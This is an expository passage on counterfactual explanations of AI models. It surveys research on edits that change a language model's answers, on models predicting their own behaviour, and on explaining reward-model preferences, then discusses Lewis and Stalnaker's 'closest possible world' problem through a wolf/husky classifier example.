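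Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had a separate model propose edits and then measured their effects. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The experiment produced an excellent near miss, with one nameable difference and a large effect. Each investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1 to $2.

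Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of prompt not in the training data, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. But a second model, trained on the same data about the first, predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The researchers therefore found no evidence that a model has special access to its own workings.

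Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained a model to predict whether its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed. The predictions it was trained to give described its behaviour before training, but that behaviour shifted slightly as it learned. Where its old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. If the model had only memorised its training data, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often. The effect disappeared when the researchers did not keep the model's behaviour close to the original during training.

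Both kinds of training address the self-prediction that Mayne and colleagues found missing. But they teach a model to judge an edit that someone else has proposed. Finding the smallest edit also requires comparing it with all other possible edits.

### Explaining a learned preference

Reward models, which help train language models, offer another test with shared words. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, then scores responses to a prompt. Only the difference between two scores has a clear meaning. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so a response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

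Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, treat each comparison as a binary classification. They list 15 attributes, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each one, a language model finds the relevant words in a response and rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. If the reward model's preference reverses, the new text is a counterfactual.

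The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of comparisons from a harmlessness dataset and 80% from a helpfulness dataset, but only 33% from a dataset with much longer responses. Two methods that made edits without the list succeeded in at most 26% of comparisons from any dataset.

One comparison involved a request about the owner of a phone number. Two reward models of the same design, trained on different data, both preferred the response that protected the owner's privacy. The first model's preference reversed when this response was made worse on any of at least five attributes, including assertiveness and appropriateness. The second model's preference reversed only for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice, a difference that the choice alone didn't reveal.

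The two models were tested on the same edits, described in the same 15 terms, so they differ in how much weight they give each term. But the rewriting model decides how large each edit is. If it made a response slightly less clear and much more harmful, harmlessness would look more important than it is.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, consider a fixed list too coarse. They train a language model to write its own descriptions of what makes a reward model score one response above another. To test a description, they add the feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. They use descriptions that move both scores in the expected direction as good examples in further training. For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's descriptions passed this test, compared with 21% for attributes from the list used by Jiang and colleagues. Passing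 this test is easier than reversing a preference, since any movement in the right direction counts. A bare label such as "verbosity" also doesn't indicate whether more or less of it raises the score, which may explain part of the difference between the two figures.

For another reward model, the method identified six superficial preferences, including padding, polished wording and an assertive tone. In one example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy". Retraining this reward model on pairs in which the worse response had such features raised its score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement may not depend on the explanations.

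### Which possible world is closest?

Even if a classifier and a person shared every feature, and the person knew exactly how the classifier weighs them, the two would still need the same standard for which changes are small.

Philosophers have the same difficulty with counterfactual statements. According to Freiesleben, the approach Wachter and colleagues adopted goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Finding that world requires ranking worlds by their similarity to ours.

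Lewis suggested that close worlds should keep the laws of nature, avoid widespread and varied departures from them, and match the facts of our world for as long as possible. Particular facts can differ without making a world much less similar. But he admitted that similarity remained under-specified and that this was the weak point of his account.

The invented bank shows why the guidance may not be enough. If the applicant's income had been 80, the bank would have approved them if their savings had stayed at 10, but not if the better-paid job had been in an expensive city and their savings had fallen to 6. The first world keeps more of the applicant's record unchanged, while the second keeps the connection between where people work and what they can save. That connection isn't a law of nature, so Lewis's criteria don't clearly favour either world.

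An explanation depends on the ranking even more than a single counterfactual statement does, because a counterfactual search starts with the outcome and uses the ranking to choose the change. Lewis and Stalnaker instead start with a given change and ask what would follow.

Suppose a zoologist and a picture editor look at the photograph of the wolf. Both know that the classifier gives 2 points for snow, 1 for yellow eyes and 1 for long legs, and that it labels the animal a husky if the total is below 3. Removing the snow would change the label to husky, and so would changing both the eyes and the legs. The zoologist considers how different the animal would be, while the editor considers how much of the picture would have to change.

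| Change | Size for the zoologist | Size for the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the snow | 1 | 6 |
| Change the eyes | 2 | 1 |
| Shorten the legs | 3 | 2 |
| Change the eyes and the legs | 5 | 3 |

For the zoologist, the smallest sufficient change is to remove the snow, and for the editor it is to change the eyes and the legs. Neither has misunderstood the classifier. Counting concepts, as CoCoX does, would favour the zoologist's answer, but only because it counts a new background and a new eye colour as equal changes. A method could instead use each person's own weights, and would then give them different but true explanations of the same decision.
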